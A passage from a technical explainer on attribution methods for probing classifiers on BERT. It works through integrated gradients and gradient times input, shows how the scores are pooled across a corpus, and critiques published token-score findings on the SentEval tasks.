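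This equivalence holds only with a zero baseline and two classes. A different baseline can change the proportions. With three or more classes, the gradient of a probability mixes the weights of all the classes, and the mixture changes along the path, so the ranking can change too.

The logit's slope is constant, so integrated gradients gives 0.833, 0.167 and 0, the same scores as gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved that these two methods and three others coincide on a linear model. They also showed that, for such a model, the scores of any group of inputs add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. In the example, setting A's vector to zero while still dividing by three lowers the logit from 0.5 to −0.333, a fall of 0.833, which equals A's score.

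In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found the same equivalence when they trained a linear probe on features extracted from the language model GPT-2. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features, all reduced to the weight times the feature's distance from the baseline. Algebra therefore guarantees that these methods agree on a linear probe's logit, so their agreement doesn't confirm the scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a second probe with a hidden layer so that the methods' scores could differ.

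If the output is a probability, integrated gradients and gradient times input can still give different averages over many sentences. For a sentence with a logit of 5 and a bias of −0.5, gradient times input uses the slope at the end of the path, which is 0.0066, while integrated gradients uses the average slope, which is 0.112. Integrated gradients therefore gives this sentence about 17 times as much weight, unless the researcher normalises the scores.

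### Probes with a hidden layer

Researchers use both linear probes and probes with a hidden layer on the SentEval tasks. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), for example, uses logistic regression and a network with 20 hidden units, both trained on averaged BERT vectors. With a hidden layer, the direction of the gradient can change along the path, so the methods can disagree about the same sentence.

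Take the same three token vectors and replace the linear probe with one that has two hidden units. Its logit is

$$z = \sigma(4x_1) + \sigma(x_2)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two numbers in the pooled vector. At the pooled vector (1, 0), the slopes are 0.071 and 0.25. Averaged along the path from zero, they are 0.482 and 0.25. The first hidden unit responds strongly near the start of the path and has almost levelled off by the end.

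| Score for the logit | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.130 | 0.083 | −0.143 | 0.071 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.405 | 0.083 | −0.006 | 0.482 |

C ranks first by absolute value with gradient times input and last with integrated gradients. The logit rises from 1 at the baseline to 1.482. Integrated gradients accounts for all of this change, and gradient times input accounts for about 15% of it.

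It is hard to predict how much this matters for a real probe. Ancona and colleagues found that a very shallow network trained on film reviews behaved almost linearly, and all the methods they compared gave equivalent scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed's probe had 32 hidden units, and the rank correlations between integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. They scored 116 features rather than tokens, so the figures may not carry over to a tense probe. Calculating both scores is the easiest way to find out. It also takes little compute, because BERT processes the sentence only once and each step of the path runs only the probe.

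In practice, a sum over discrete steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value. They recommend comparing the total with the actual change in output and adding steps if the two don't match. In the example above, the total from their formula is 19% too low with five steps and 5% too low with 20. The trapezoidal rule, which gives the two endpoints half weight, comes within 1% with five steps.

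Many sets of scores have the same total, so completeness doesn't prove that a particular set is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore argue from axioms. One is that an input should receive the same score in any two networks that compute the same function, even if their weights differ. Another is that two inputs that play identical roles and have identical values should receive equal scores. Among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always satisfies the second axiom.

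*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Averaging over several paths can also satisfy the axioms but give a different answer. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns the whole change to the first input, while a Shapley method, from the family that includes SHAP, splits it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

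A probe with a hidden layer can contain interactions of this kind, which a single score per token can't fully describe. Integrated gradients is still the better default for such a probe, because the sum of its scores can be used to check the calculation. For a linear probe's logit, gradient times input is enough.

### From one sentence to a corpus

Scores for one sentence may reflect a quirk of that sentence, so researchers usually combine them across a test set. Mohebbi and colleagues grouped the scores by token type, so that all occurrences of "the" form one type and all occurrences of "##s" form another. For each layer, they plotted the four types with the highest absolute normalised scores among those with more than 128 occurrences. Each of these choices affects which types appear in the plots.

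The signed average of a token type's scores shows whether the type consistently favours one class, while the absolute average shows how much it moves the output in either direction. A type that scores +0.4 in half its sentences and −0.4 in the other half has a signed average of zero and an absolute average of 0.4. Noise can only increase the absolute average, so even a type with small random scores averages above zero.

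The sign of a token's score can be informative. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the tokens with the most negative scores from a language model's input, the model's preference for the desired answer rose, and removing the most positive ones lowered it. Signs are less reliable in complex networks. In a large image classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tested predicted signs poorly. Reporting both averages takes little extra work.

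A signed average also describes a tendency that individual sentences may not follow. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features in GPT-2 and measured the effect on its preference for "wonderful" over "awful". For their linear probe, scores from the sentence itself correlated with these effects at 0.14 among active features. Scores averaged over the whole dataset correlated at −0.31.

Raw scores are normalised within each sentence because they vary with the probe's confidence, the sentence's length and the typical size of the vectors in a layer. Dividing each score by the sum of the absolute scores turns the example's scores into shares of 0.833, 0.167 and 0. Ebert and colleagues instead scaled each text's scores to unit length, which here would give 0.981, 0.196 and 0. Both methods remove the factors 1/*n* and *p*(1 − *p*).

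Shares depend on sentence length. The average share is 20% in a five-token sentence and 4% in a 25-token sentence, so token types that occur mostly in short sentences look more important. Multiplying each share by the number of tokens in the sentence corrects this. Normalising also gives full weight to sentences in which every raw score is close to zero, so it's worth checking whether the results change without those sentences.

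**Merging word pieces.** If a table lists whole words, the scores of each word's pieces have to be combined. Adding them preserves the total. If A and B were two pieces of one word, that word would contribute 0.833 + 0.167 = 1 to the logit. The signed scores should be added before the absolute value is taken, because one piece may raise the logit while another lowers it.

*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) averaged the vectors of a word's pieces before training its linear probes. Doing this in a sentence probe would change the prediction as well as the scores. In the example, it would leave two word vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −2), and change the logit from 0.5 to 0.25. Averaging first gives each word equal weight, while the 2021 method gives a word more weight if the tokenizer splits it. Averaging also makes it impossible to study endings such as "##s" separately,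 which Mohebbi and colleagues' analysis requires.

Ebert and colleagues kept only the score with the largest absolute value when a type occurred several times in one text. This favours common words, which have more chances to produce an extreme score. Averaging over all occurrences of a type avoids the problem.

A type's average share measures its effect when it occurs, and its total measures its effect across the corpus. A type with 8,000 occurrences and an average share of 0.02 has a total of 160. A type with 400 occurrences and an average of 0.2 has a total of 80, so it ranks lower by total but higher by average.

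Averaging scores by token type also hides which tokens score highly together. Ebert and colleagues grouped 2,500 film reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative, using the five highest-scoring tokens in each review. In one of the five groups, the top tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", and 98% of the reviews contained a numerical rating such as "4 / 10". The classifier could predict the label directly from the rating. A list of average scores by type would have shown the digits and the slash separately.

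They left special tokens and punctuation out of their lists of top terms. A probing study shouldn't exclude these tokens by default, since a mean-pooled probe can draw on [SEP] or a full stop as easily as on a word.

**Setting a minimum frequency.** The average score of a rare token type is unreliable. If its occurrences are independent, the standard error is about 9% of the standard deviation of individual scores with 128 occurrences, and about 45% with five. Wu and Ong required only five occurrences. The lowest-ranked entries in their table include the fragments "ka" and "ni", whose ranks may be based on only a handful of sentences.

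Requiring a token to occur more than 128 times in 10,000 sentences excludes most individual verbs and nouns, leaving a list made up largely of function words, punctuation and common endings. A tense probe might rely mainly on the main verb in every sentence without any single verb appearing on the list. Grouping tokens by part of speech, or by whether they belong to the main verb, keeps rare words in the analysis.

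The whole procedure for a two-class probe with one logit is short:

```
for each test sentence:
    H = token vectors at the chosen layer    # without [CLS] and padding
    n = number of rows in H
    m = mean of the rows of H
    g = gradient of probe_logit at m         # for a linear probe, g = w

    for i in 1..n:
        score[i] = dot(g, H[i]) / n

    size = sum of abs(score[i]) over all i
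    if size is almost zero: set the sentence aside

    for i in 1..n:
        share = n * score[i] / size          # n corrects for length
        append share to signed[type of token i]
        append abs(share) to absolute[type of token i]

for each token type with more than 128 entries:
    print type, count, mean(signed), mean(absolute)
```

For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, *g* becomes the average of the gradients at evenly spaced points between zero and *m*. Before normalising, the scores should add up to the logit at *m* minus the logit at zero. With a linear probe, the sum should match that difference to within rounding error, and a larger gap usually means the code averaged one set of tokens for the probe and scored a different set, for instance by leaving out [SEP] when scoring.

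## What the scores showed on five probing tasks

Mohebbi and colleagues applied their scoring formula to BERT-base-uncased, which has 110 million parameters. For each of five SentEval tasks at each of the 12 layers, they trained a probe three times, then measured accuracy and computed token scores on the test sentences. They ran the same evaluation on RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training procedure, and found "highly similar patterns", but published only the BERT results.

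The table compares the accuracy of these probes with that of Conneau and colleagues' probe on averaged fastText word vectors. Those vectors ignore context, so a large gain over that probe suggests that BERT's use of context helped.

| Task | Layer 1 | Best layers | Layer 12 | fastText average | High-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 91% | 91% (layer 1) | 44% | not comparable | [SEP] and the full stop, in higher layers |
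| Tense | 87% | 89% (4 to 12) | 89% | 89% | "##ed", "##s" |
| ObjNum | 82% | 86% (5 to 7) | 83% | 80% | "a", "an", "##s" |
| BShift | 57% | 91% (7 to 10) | 89% | 51% | the two swapped words |
| CoordInv | 55% | 76% (9) | 72% | 55% | "and", "but" |

BERT does no better than an average of context-free vectors on Tense, so a token could score highly there simply because of which word it is. It gains about 40 points on BShift, where the average is almost useless for detecting swapped words. Mohebbi and colleagues published the token scores as plots, so the leading tokens are clear but the exact values aren't.

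They followed up the scores with several other analyses. One, a rank correlation between token scores and swapped positions, depends on the trained probe. The others (t-SNE plots, cosine distances and attention norms) use only BERT's own vectors and attention. These involve no training on the task labels, so their results can't come from a probe learning the task itself, but they also can't show what a probe relies on.

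### Sentence length

Accuracy on sentence length falls from 91% at layer 1 to 78% at layer 6, 59% at layer 9 and 43% at layer 11, and is 44% at layer 12. Only exact answers count as correct. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, 44% accuracy corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 words, and 91% to about 0.3. On that assumption, the layer-12 probe would be within one word of the right answer about 92% of the time.

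Mohebbi and colleagues attribute the decline to BERT's position vectors, which fade as the layers transform them. In *Open Sesame* (2019), Lin, Tan and Frank measured position more directly by training classifiers to pick out the token at a given place in the sentence. They concluded that BERT discards a significant amount of positional information between layers 3 and 4. But length accuracy drops by only four points there, from 89% to 85%. It falls most steeply much later, by nine points between layers 8 and 9 and ten between layers 9 and 10. The two tasks differ enough that these results don't contradict each other, but the results suggest that a length probe may use more than the positions of individual tokens.

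In the higher layers, the highest-scoring tokens are [SEP] and the full stop. These usually come at the end of the input, so a vector that encoded its own position would also encode the sentence's approximate length.

Mohebbi and colleagues looked for a record of position in the token vectors using t-SNE, a method that places long vectors on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. They mapped the vectors for [SEP], the full stop, "the" and "and", and coloured each point by the token's position in its sentence. In the final layers, the colours still form a distinct pattern for [SEP] and the full stop but not for "the" or "and". They concluded that sentence-ending tokens help carry positional information to the higher layers.

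The comparison with "the" is not quite fair, because the position of "the" is much less closely tied to sentence length than that of [SEP], which is fixed by the number of tokens before it. Anything in the [SEP] vector that varies with sentence length would therefore produce a colour pattern. The maps show that [SEP] vectors vary with sentence length, but not that BERT has retained information about their position itself.

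### How averaging can reveal length

[SEP] could also get a high score without its vector containing any information about length. This argument is simple arithmetic, not a published finding about BERT.

The probe's input is the average of *n* token vectors, one of which belongs to [SEP]. If the [SEP] vector is identical in every sentence and has a component of 10 in a direction where the other tokens have none, the average has a component of 10/*n*, which is 1 for ten tokens and 0.5 for twenty. A probe can use the size of this component to predict the number of tokens. [SEP] would get a high attribution score because it alone supplies the component, even though its vector is the same in every sentence.

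Averaging can even hide a position that [SEP] does store. If the component grows in proportion to position, it might be 10 in a ten-token sentence and 20 in a twenty-token one. Dividing by *n* gives 1 in both cases, and the difference disappears. More generally, if the component is *a* + *bn*, the average contains

$$\frac{a + bn}{n} = b + \frac{a}{n}$$

Only *a*/*n* varies with length, which is dilution again. Information about a stored position could still remain after averaging if the component followed a curve instead of a straight line, which is quite possible because BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions.

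Dilution is an imprecise cue in long sentences. Going from 10 tokens to 11 changes the component from 1 to 0.909, but going from 20 to 21 changes it only from 0.5 to 0.476, so a probe that depended on dilution would tend to make larger errors on longer sentences. It would also have to correct for punctuation and split words, because the divisor is the number of tokens, while the task measures length in words.

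Earlier experiments show that averaging word vectors makes sentence length predictable. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) averaged word vectors that contained no position information. A classifier that chose between eight length ranges was right 45% to 65% of the time, depending on the size of the vectors, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common range. Replacing every word with a random one lowered accuracy only slightly, so the classifier wasn't relying mainly on words that are typical of long sentences.

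Adi and colleagues found that the average vector gets shorter as sentences get longer. The numbers in word vectors are spread roughly around zero, so they cancel out more as more vectors are averaged. This differs from the dilution of a single [SEP] vector, but both effects come from averaging, and neither depends on the vectors recording position. Conneau and colleagues' fastText average also reached 66.6% on the original six-way SentLen task, where guessing gets 20%.

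The [CLS] results also fit this explanation. The probe that used only the [CLS] vector, which isn't divided by the number of tokens, did worse than the mean-pooled probe at every layer. But averaging also combines any positional information left in the other tokens' vectors, so dilution may not explain the whole gap.

The t-SNE maps are the best evidence against dilution as the sole explanation. They show individual vectors before any averaging, so dilution can't have produced their patterns. In the final layers, [SEP] vectors differ between short and long sentences. It is still unclear whether the probe uses those differences, the dilution or both.

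A substitution test could separate the effect of length information stored in [SEP] from the effect of dilution. The researcher replaces the layer 12 [SEP] vector in every test sentence with the average layer 12 [SEP] vector from the training sentences, recalculates the pooled vector with the same divisor, and gives it to the trained probe. This removes any length information stored in [SEP] but preserves the dilution. If accuracy stays near 44%, the probe doesn't need the stored information. If it falls sharply, the probe was using differences between [SEP] vectors. The researcher also needs to replace the full stop's vector, both alone and together with [SEP]'s, because either token may make up for the loss of the other.

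A probe trained on the [SEP] vector alone involves no averaging, so good accuracy would show that the vector itself contains length information, whether or not the mean-pooled probe uses it.

The sign of the [SEP] score would be easier to check. Under pure dilution, a larger [SEP] component in the average means a shorter sentence, so [SEP] should lower the length estimate. A consistently positive score would count against this explanation. The published plots show only absolute values, not signs. They also don't show whether [SEP] and the full stop score higher because of a more general bias towards late positions in BERT attributions.

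### Verb tense and object number

Accuracy on Tense and ObjNum varies little between layers. On Tense, the endings "##ed" and "##s" have consistently high scores. On ObjNum, the highest-scoring tokens include "a", "an" and "##s".

All of these cues make sense. "##ed" typically marks a past-tense verb, and "##s" can mark a present-tense verb or a plural noun. "A" and "an" introduce singular nouns, often including the object. A probe can also use the endings on unfamiliar target words in the test set, since different verbs can share the ending "##ed".

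*Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) independently supports the importance of endings. It compared ways of representing a split word by one of its pieces and found that the last piece was generally better than the first for predicting grammatical features and parts of speech. The difference was larger in lower layers, and smaller in English than in languages with richer systems of endings.

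However, a token with a high average score may not explain most of the probe's predictions. "##ed" appears only when the tokenizer splits a verb, so the tense probe must use something else in sentences without a split verb. A token could pass the frequency threshold by occurring in as few as 1.3% of the test sentences, and Mohebbi and colleagues don't report how often the leading tokens occur.

They describe the articles and "##s" as "mainly responsible" for encoding object number. The scores don't support so strong a claim, because other tokens may contain the same information without the probe relying on them. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, tested for this by training a separate probe for each word position in five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge." They designed the sentences so that only the target word revealed the answer, and confirmed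 that context-free vectors for the other words did no better than chance.

In BERT's final layer, Klafka and Ettinger could predict the object's number well from the vector of any word in the sentence, including "the" and the subject. Attention had evidently spread the information across all five words. So "a" and "##s" may be the most useful tokens for a mean-pooled probe, but other tokens also encode number. Klafka and Ettinger also tested three verb properties, of which tense was the hardest to predict from BERT's vectors.

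The scores for articles are also harder to interpret because "a" marks a noun as singular even before BERT processes the sentence. Its vector could score highly at every layer just by continuing to identify the word. Klafka and Ettinger's sentences avoid this problem by using "the", which goes with both singular and plural nouns.

### Two kinds of "##s"

The ending "##s" has the same vocabulary vector whether it marks a plural noun or a present-tense verb, so only the surrounding tokens can distinguish the two uses. Mohebbi and colleagues made t-SNE maps of "##s" vectors from the Tense sentences, coloured by whether the sentence was labelled past or present. For comparison, they added two present-tense verbs that the tokenizer had left whole, "does" and "works", and two irregular plurals, "men" and "children".

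After the initial layers, the "##s" vectors form two clusters, one near "does" and "works" and the other near "men" and "children". The plural cluster can contain both colours because plural nouns occur in both past- and present-tense sentences.

This is good evidence that BERT uses context to separate the two meanings, and it doesn't depend on a probe. The reference words make it more convincing because "men" has no "##s", yet its vectors lie near those of plural endings. The separation also helps explain how one token can be useful for both tasks, since a tense probe can respond to the verbal "##s" without responding to every plural noun.

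The maps don't measure how clean the separation is, and t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The colours also show the tense of the sentence, not whether each "##s" belongs to a noun or a verb. A part-of-speech tagger could supply that label. The share of each vector's nearest neighbours with the same label would then measure the separation in the full 768 dimensions.

### Two swapped words

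On BShift, accuracy rises from 57% at layer 1 to 72% at layer 2 and 84% at layer 3, and it stays at 91% from layer 7 to layer 10. From layer 2 onward, accuracy with BERT's vectors is higher than the 63.8% that Conneau and colleagues got with a simple classifier based on word pairs.

A list of high-scoring token types doesn't help much with this task because any two words can be swapped. The dataset also doesn't mark which words were swapped. Mohebbi and colleagues therefore took the intact test sentences and randomly swapped two adjacent words in each, avoiding punctuation and the start of the sentence. This gave them both versions of each sentence and the exact location of every swap.

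In one randomly chosen sentence, swapping "at" and "the" greatly increased the scores of both words. To check whether this was typical, the researchers labeled each token in a sentence 1 if it belonged to a swapped word and 0 otherwise. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between these labels and the attribution scores, and averaged it over the test set. The correlation rises markedly over the first few layers for the altered sentences, but not for the intact ones.

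These correlations can't get close to 1, because the scores take many values and the markers only two. If *k* of the *n* tokens belong to swapped words and have the *k* highest scores, with no ties among the scores, the correlation is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{3k(n-k)}{n^2-1}}$$

With two swapped tokens, the maximum correlation is about 0.70 in a ten-token sentence and 0.52 in a twenty-token sentence, so a correlation of 0.4 in the longer sentence would be fairly strong. Comparing the altered and intact versions of the same sentences avoids most of this problem because both versions have the same maximum.

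The next analysis dispenses with the probe. It compares a token's vector in the intact sentence with its vector in the altered one, using the cosine distance:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The distance is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. For (2, 1) and (1, 2), it is 0.2. The swapped tokens change more than the others, and across the layers their average distance closely follows the probe's accuracy. Mohebbi and colleagues say this supports their hypothesis that BERT encodes the abnormality in the swapped tokens themselves.

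They then looked for the source of the change in BERT's attention. An attention weight alone can be misleading, because a large weight on a short vector adds little. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.3, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.8. This matters for [SEP], which Clark and colleagues suggest heads attend to as a "no-op", a way of doing nothing.

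Mohebbi and colleagues used a measure that combines the weight with the vector it multiplies, developed by Kobayashi and colleagues in 2020. For the contribution of token *j* to token *i* at one layer, it is

$$\beta_{ij} = \left\| \sum_{\text{heads}} \alpha_{ij}\, f(h_j) \right\|$$

Here α is a head's attention weight, and *f* turns the token vector into what that head would add to the layer's output. They calculated this attention norm for every pair of tokens in both versions of a sentence, put the altered version back in its original order and subtracted one set of values from the other. They then lined up all the sentences at the swap and averaged the differences.

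Most of the change occurs around the swap. The two words draw different amounts from their neighbours, which directly affects their vectors. The changes spread only slightly to other tokens in higher layers. This result agrees with the attribution scores and doesn't depend on a probe. However, the norm measures only the size of each contribution, so it misses changes in direction. It also leaves out the layer's input vector, which BERT adds to the attention output.

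Neither measure shows that the vectors encode an error in the sentence. Swapping two words gives both of them new positions and new neighbours, so their vectors would change even if the result were good English. A useful control would be a set of swaps that keep the sentence grammatical, such as "a cold dark night" and "a dark cold night". If ungrammatical swaps changed the vectors much more, that would strengthen the case that the vectors encode the error. For now, the probe's accuracy is the best evidence that they do, since a probe could reach 91% only if altered sentences shared something that intact ones lacked.

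### Two swapped clauses

CoordInv is harder. Accuracy starts at 55%, the same as for the fastText average, reaches 76% at layer 9 and falls to 72% at layer 12. The coordinators "and" and "but" are among the highest-scoring tokens, and their scores increase notably through the layers.

When Mohebbi and colleagues kept only the test sentences with "and" or "but" as the coordinator, 9,883 out of 10,000 remained. The finding about these leading tokens therefore applies to nearly the whole test set, which may not be true of the finding about "##ed" on the Tense task.

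The researchers restored the original clause order in the inverted sentences and compared each token's vector in the two versions. The coordinators' vectors changed considerably, and the cosine distance between the two versions followed a similar trend across layers to the coordinators' attribution scores and the probe's accuracy. The vectors of other words hardly changed.

Position probably doesn't explain this result. In "the glass broke and i cut myself .", reversing the clauses moves "glass" from second place to sixth but leaves "and" in fourth, so the words that move furthest can be the ones whose vectors change least. More plausibly, "and" collects information about what comes before and after it, and reversing the clauses swaps the two.

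But the same would happen in a harmless inversion, such as changing "he sang and she danced" to "she danced and he sang", which means much the same. Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that BERT "somehow encodes oddity" in the coordinator. Their distances would fit equally well if the coordinator encoded the order of the clauses and the probe learned which orders are odd. Comparing reversible sentences with ones where the order matters would help decide between these explanations.

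Results from a different anomaly detection method, which also works without a labelled probe, partly match the layer pattern. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the token vectors from 1,000 ordinary sentences, then scored each token in a new sentence by how improbable its vector was. They tested the method on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and counted it as correct if the unacceptable sentence had the higher total score.

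BERT did best at layer 9, which is also the peak for CoordInv and among the best layers for BShift. At the last layer, the method's accuracy dropped sharply, whereas BShift accuracy is only two points below its maximum. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn which differences matter for its task, but a vector may be improbable just because the word is unusual. In the lower layers, the improbability scores largely tracked how rare each token was.

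### No replications so far

No one appears to have published a replication of the 2021 token scores, either on BERT or on a newer encoder. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, repeats the finding about sentence-ending tokens but adds no new evidence. Mohebbi and colleagues mention RoBERTa results that would have been the closest thing to a second test, but they did not publish them.

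Layer-by-layer accuracy has received more attention. *MoLEx* (2025), for example, includes results for RoBERTa on all ten SentEval tasks. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021), by Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, including all three researchers from the token study, covers two models related to BERT. It reports that ELECTRA tends to encode linguistic knowledge in deeper layers, while XLNet concentrates it in earlier ones. Even if the same tokens had the most influence in those models, they might have it at different layers.

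Other studies have used different methods to find what a probe's predictions are based on. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) built 247 tasks in 42 languages, in which a probe predicts a grammatical feature of one marked word. When they hid parts of the sentence from two multilingual models, hiding the marked word reduced accuracy most. They also used Shapley values, which divide credit among positions in the sentence, and found that in 172 of the tasks the probes relied more on the words before the marked word than on those after it.

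These results fit the high scores for verb and noun endings, but they are not a direct test. Acs and colleagues specified which word to probe, while a mean-pooled sentence probe isn't given that information.

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* gives a reason to take the prominence of function words and punctuation seriously, even though the frequency threshold in the 2021 study favours them. It examined the geometry of token vectors in BERT and four other language models without training a probe. In the early layers, some tokens act as "repelling magnets", meaning that other tokens' vectors tend to be shorter the more closely they align with the magnet's direction. These magnet tokens were overwhelmingly function words. Setting their vectors to zero in a BERT model trained to label parts of speech reduced its accuracy from 91% to below 10%. This is evidence that the tokens matter to BERT's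 processing, but the experiment did not test the particular scores of "a" or [SEP].

The closest recent work on newer models is *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), which scores tokens for probes that predict how two things are related. In examples inspected by eye, the paper's scoring method often picked out relevant words such as "crosses" when the probe was right, and did so more often than gradient times activation, a close relative of the 2021 score. But in a systematic comparison, the correlation between a token's score and how typical the word was of the predicted relation averaged only about 0.1 in each model. Tense and number may be easier cases, because English often marks them with a specific ending or article.

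## Reading token scores beside probing accuracy

Probing accuracy measures a probe's performance over a whole dataset, while an attribution score describes one token in one prediction. For newer language models, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the number a probe outputs for a single prompt from its accuracy over held-out examples.

A linear probe's accuracy can't be calculated from average token scores. The scores in a sentence add up to the logit minus the bias, and the prediction depends only on whether the logit is positive. If the bias is zero, the main verb scores 3 and the other tokens total −1, then the logit is 2 and the probe predicts "past". Doubling the verb's score to 6 would not change the prediction. But in a sentence with a logit of 0.1, lowering one token's score by 0.2 would reverse the prediction.

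Some importance measures do divide up predictive performance. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) defines a feature's importance as the predictive power it contributes, and introduces SAGE to calculate it. SAGE measures a model's average error with different sets of features available, then uses Shapley values to divide the reduction in error among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* places SAGE one level above methods that explain single predictions. Sentences have no fixed list of features, so a researcher applying SAGE to them would first have to define groups such as main verbs, other verbs, articles and [SEP].

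### Equal accuracy from different tokens

Mohebbi and colleagues report 89% accuracy on Tense at every layer from 4 to 12, but the probes at those layers may rely on different tokens. In "the glass broke and i cut myself .", the layer 4 probe's logit might get 2 from "broke" and 1 from "cut", while the layer 12 probe's logit gets 3 from [SEP]. With a bias of zero, both logits are 3. If this happened in every sentence, the two probes would have identical accuracy even though their scores came from entirely different tokens.

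The two probes may be right about different sentences. Each is wrong on 11% of the test set, so if their errors never overlap, they disagree on 22% of it. Counting these disagreements is a useful step before comparing token scores.

A token can also score highly at two layers for different reasons. The ending "##s" scores highly on Tense throughout BERT, but the vectors for its noun and verb uses separate only after the initial layers. A probe on layer 1 may have to treat every "##s" much the same, while a probe on a later layer can respond mainly to verbs.

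### Several sufficient tokens, or none that stands out

In "yesterday she smiled and waved", suppose "yesterday", "smiled" and "waved" each add 2 to the logit for "past" and nothing else matters. The logit is 6. All three tokens score highly, but removing just one of them would lower the logit to 4 and leave the prediction as "past". This is probably common on Tense, because most verbs in a sentence share a tense. To find out whether such tokens matter, a researcher has to remove them together as well as one at a time.

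Evidence can also be spread across so many tokens that none stands out. If each of 25 tokens adds 0.2 to the logit, the total is 5 and the probe gives "past" a probability of 99.3%, but each token's share of the score is only 4%. A probe could classify every sentence correctly with evidence spread this evenly.

This pattern can arise in two ways. Attention may have copied the same information into all 25 vectors, in which case a probe trained on any one of them would do well. Or each token may hold its own weak cue. If 25 independent cues are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 85% of the time, but a probe on a single token would reach only 60%. The attribution scores can look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires training probes on single tokens.

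*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* measures how thinly a score is spread by counting how many attention heads it takes to reach 95% of the total absolute score. If we count tokens instead, the even example takes 24 out of 25. In that paper, relations whose scores were concentrated in fewer heads tended to have higher precision, meaning that a larger share of the probe's predictions of that relation were correct. Palit and colleagues similarly found more concentrated attribution at layers where a probe for toxic language was accurate, though the pattern was weaker for truthfulness. Both results are correlations, and both concern components inside a model, not tokens. Concentrated scores may often accompany high accuracy, but the 25-token example shows that a probe can be accurate without them.

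### High average scores in few sentences

Suppose "##ed", which occurs only in split verbs, appears in 5% of the Tense test sentences. Suppose also that the probe is always right on those sentences but would be at chance without the token. "##ed" then raises accuracy on them from 50% to 100%, which adds 2.5 points over the whole test set. The probe is 39 points above chance, so something else must account for the other 36.5.

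On a balanced two-class task, a token that appears in a fraction *f* of the sentences can add at most *f*/2 to accuracy in this way. The limit rises to *f* if the probe would always misclassify those sentences using the other tokens alone. A token type that barely passes the 2021 study's threshold of 128 occurrences could add at most about 0.6 percentage points under the first limit and 1.3 under the second.

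The numerical ratings in the film reviews studied by Ebert and colleagues are a real example. The digits scored highly, but the researchers' search patterns matched ratings in only about 12% of reviews, and the classifier was 93% accurate. If the classifier guessed on every review without a rating, perfect use of the ratings would explain about 6 of its 43 percentage points above chance. In their sample, only half of the reviews with ratings were in the group whose top tokens were digits. Most of the others had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens, so even a revealing token doesn't always score highly where it occurs.

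Xie and Al-Moubayed found the same problem with features inside GPT-2. The features with the highest scores across the dataset were often inactive in a given sentence, so switching them off there changed nothing. Conversely, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) found that in models of mortality risk, a feature with low overall importance can be extremely important for particular people. It recommends showing the size of an effect separately from how common it is. For token types, this can be done by adding a column with the share of sentences that contain each type.

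### Scores from a probe near chance

On CoordInv, where the probe has to detect swapped clauses, accuracy at layer 1 is 55%. With 10,000 test sentences the standard error is about half a point, so the probe is clearly better than chance. But a probe that labeled 10% of the sentences correctly and chose labels at random for the rest would also be expected to score 55%.

Gradient times input gives every token a score however poor the probe is, and normalising the scores hides how weak the probe is. In a three-token sentence with a bias of zero, scores of 0.04, −0.02 and 0.02 give a logit of 0.04 and a probability of 51%. The tokens' shares of the total absolute score are 50%, 25% and 25%. Scores a hundred times larger give a logit of 4 and a probability of 98%, but the shares are the same.

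The probe at layer 1 can barely do the task, so a list of its top tokens is poor evidence about where BERT encodes clause order. Reporting the average size of the logit next to the token shares helps reveal an uncertain probe, but accuracy is still necessary because a probe can be confident and wrong.

### Sentences the probe gets wrong

The correct label for "She reads the letter he wrote." is "present". Suppose "wrote" adds 2.4 to the logit for "past", "reads" subtracts 1, and the other tokens and the bias contribute nothing. The logit is 1.4, so the probe wrongly predicts "past" with 80% probability.

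The signs reverse when scores are computed for the correct class, so "reads" scores 1 and "wrote" scores −2.4. Someone looking for the token with the highest positive score would then pick "reads", which is evidence against the probe's answer, and miss "wrote", which is the source of the mistake.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), a study of image classifiers, explains the predicted class, arguing that using the true label makes the model's accuracy a confounding factor when judging explanations. In one of its examples, a network mistakes a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the explanation highlights the shark's tail instead of its whole body. According to *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024), many evaluations of attribution in text avoid the issue by using only correct predictions. That study also tested misclassified texts because they help in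 understanding a model.

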